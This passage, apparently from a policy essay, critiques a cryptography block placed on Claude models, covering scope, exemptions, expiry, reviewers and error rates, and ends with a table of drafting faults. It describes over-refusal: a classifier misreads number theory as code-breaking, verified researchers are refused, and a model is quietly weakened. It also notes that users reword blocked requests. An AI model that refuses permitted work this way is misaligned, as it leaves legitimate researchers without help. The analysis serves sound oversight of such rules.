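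The scope names five algorithms or families so that the list doesn't reveal which of them is weak. ML-KEM and ML-DSA are post-quantum standards, and the companies say the secret weaknesses don't affect them. Blocking research on these two therefore needs separate evidence, and the published attack is weak evidence because no quantum computer can yet carry it out. A better reason is that a practical attack would do more damage as more organisations switch to them. For the same reason, it is urgent to let honest researchers look for flaws now, so their applications get the faster decision.

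The carve-outs protect work that reduces the danger. An engineer replacing RSA in a hospital's records system has to ask which old settings are unsafe and whether the new ones work. A student has to study how people broke earlier ciphers. Both may mention attacks in their requests, but neither is asking for a new one.

The deadlines for deciding exemptions look feasible, because Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* already aims to decide basic applications in two days and applications for authorised attack testing in two weeks, although high demand is delaying the second group. Individuals can apply for the basic tier with a government identity document, which would suit a mathematician who works alone. Anthropic works with the US government to review applications for the highest tier. Copying that arrangement for cryptography could give the government a say over which academics may study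 its codes, as Grubbs fears. The order therefore requires researchers to report a practical attack but lets them publish without waiting for permission.

The danger from broken encryption may last for years, but the safety margin is needed only while the classifier misclassifies number theory as code-breaking. Anthropic took 59 days to fix a similar problem in biology, so 60 days is a fair first guess. The companies had been talking to the government for months, so a complete finding of necessity should have been ready on the first day.

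At expiry, the existing classifier could enforce the narrower rule with a higher threshold. The reviewer will know by 6 August whether the companies met their own deadline for switching, which falls five weeks earlier. Even after the switch, adversaries could still use a new attack to read old messages they had recorded, so the reviewer would have to judge how much of that material is still sensitive.

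The review panel could consist of two academic cryptographers and an engineer who is managing a switch to the new standards. The NSA should give evidence to the panel but not have a vote. VandeHei considers it the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the strongest models and handle a sudden encryption crisis. But it reportedly asked for the pause, and a code-breaking agency may gain from a weakness that stays secret.

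The 5% limit on errors applies only to people who regularly work on cryptography. The notice repeats a helpful point from Anthropic's Usage Policy, that encountering a block "does not by itself indicate a violation", because few people who have just been blocked will look for it there.

### Anthropic's measures against the model order

| Field | What Anthropic had announced by 8 December | Result |
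|---|---|---|
| Threat and evidence | The general threat, with the findings withheld | Cannot be judged from outside |
| Scope | The kinds of research covered and the three models | Met, though the boundary with ordinary mathematics is unclear |
| Carve-outs | Building encryption, fixing bugs and updating code | Partly met, with no mention of teaching |
| Exemptions | None, even for verified security professionals | Missing |
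| First period | No date | Missing |
| Lifting conditions | A promise to keep reducing false positives | Missing |
| Default at expiry | No expiry, so the block continues | Missing |
| Reviewer | Nobody named | Missing in public; an internal reviewer may exist |
| Error measures | An expected share of Opus sessions | Partly met, with no false-positive rate |
| Notice text | A "cryptanalysis" label promised "soon", and a feedback command in Claude Code | Partly met |

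Anthropic did some things better than in June. It announced the block on the day it began, listed the affected models, and admitted that it would stop some permitted work. A cryptographer who reads the announcement can at least understand a sudden refusal, whereas users of Fable 5 had no such explanation when Anthropic secretly weakened the model's help with AI development.

The four missing fields that concern time and exemptions would have been easy to fill in. Anthropic already had an application system for security professionals, with published conditions and target times. It could have granted them no exemptions from the new rule for the first two weeks, while it worked out suitable checks, and given a date for accepting applications. Stating an end date also reveals nothing about the weaknesses.

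Anthropic also departed from its usual practice by giving customers no notice of the cryptography rule. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) appeared on 8 October and took effect on 12 November, which gave customers 35 days to prepare. Skipping notice for the cryptography rule is defensible, because a warning might have prompted someone to run as many attacks as possible before the deadline. But a company that skips the normal notice because of an emergency has more reason to set an early review.

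Outsiders cannot judge whether the block is necessary. On 2 December US agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", so the block would probably fail the Siracusa standard for derogations. It might well pass the standard for ordinary limitations if the confidential tests show that public models can make progress on the weaknesses. Anthropic has not announced the results of any such test.

It is also unclear how much of this was the government's idea. The companies consulted officials closely on "what to disclose and when", but did not say whether officials had asked for limits on customers. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. VandeHei likens this to "a secret regulatory regime", but mostly praises the government's approach as smart and proactive. If officials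 did request the block on Claude, the order should say so, so that customers know whether to complain to Anthropic or to the government.

### Common drafting faults

| Fault | How it shows in practice |
|---|---|
| One rule covers publishing, research and answers | A good reason to withhold a paper becomes a reason to refuse a student's question |
| Evidence of one danger supports a block on another | Weaknesses in old encryption justify stopping research on its replacements |
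| The written policy is wider than the safeguard | The model answers a question about factoring, and the user has broken the rules |
| The scope relies on alarming words | The classifier stops an engineer who asks which old cipher to remove |
| The exemption programme omits the new rule | A verified researcher gets the same refusal as a stranger |
| The error rate is an average over all customers | The reported figure is tiny, while a whole profession has lost the tool |
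| The developer controls the lifting condition | The new classifier is always nearly ready |
| The order has a review date but no expiry | Reviewers find the block unnecessary, and it continues anyway |
| The reviewer cannot see the secret evidence | Every renewal repeats the developer's own summary |
| The notice gives no date or route of appeal | Users reword the request several times, then move to another model |
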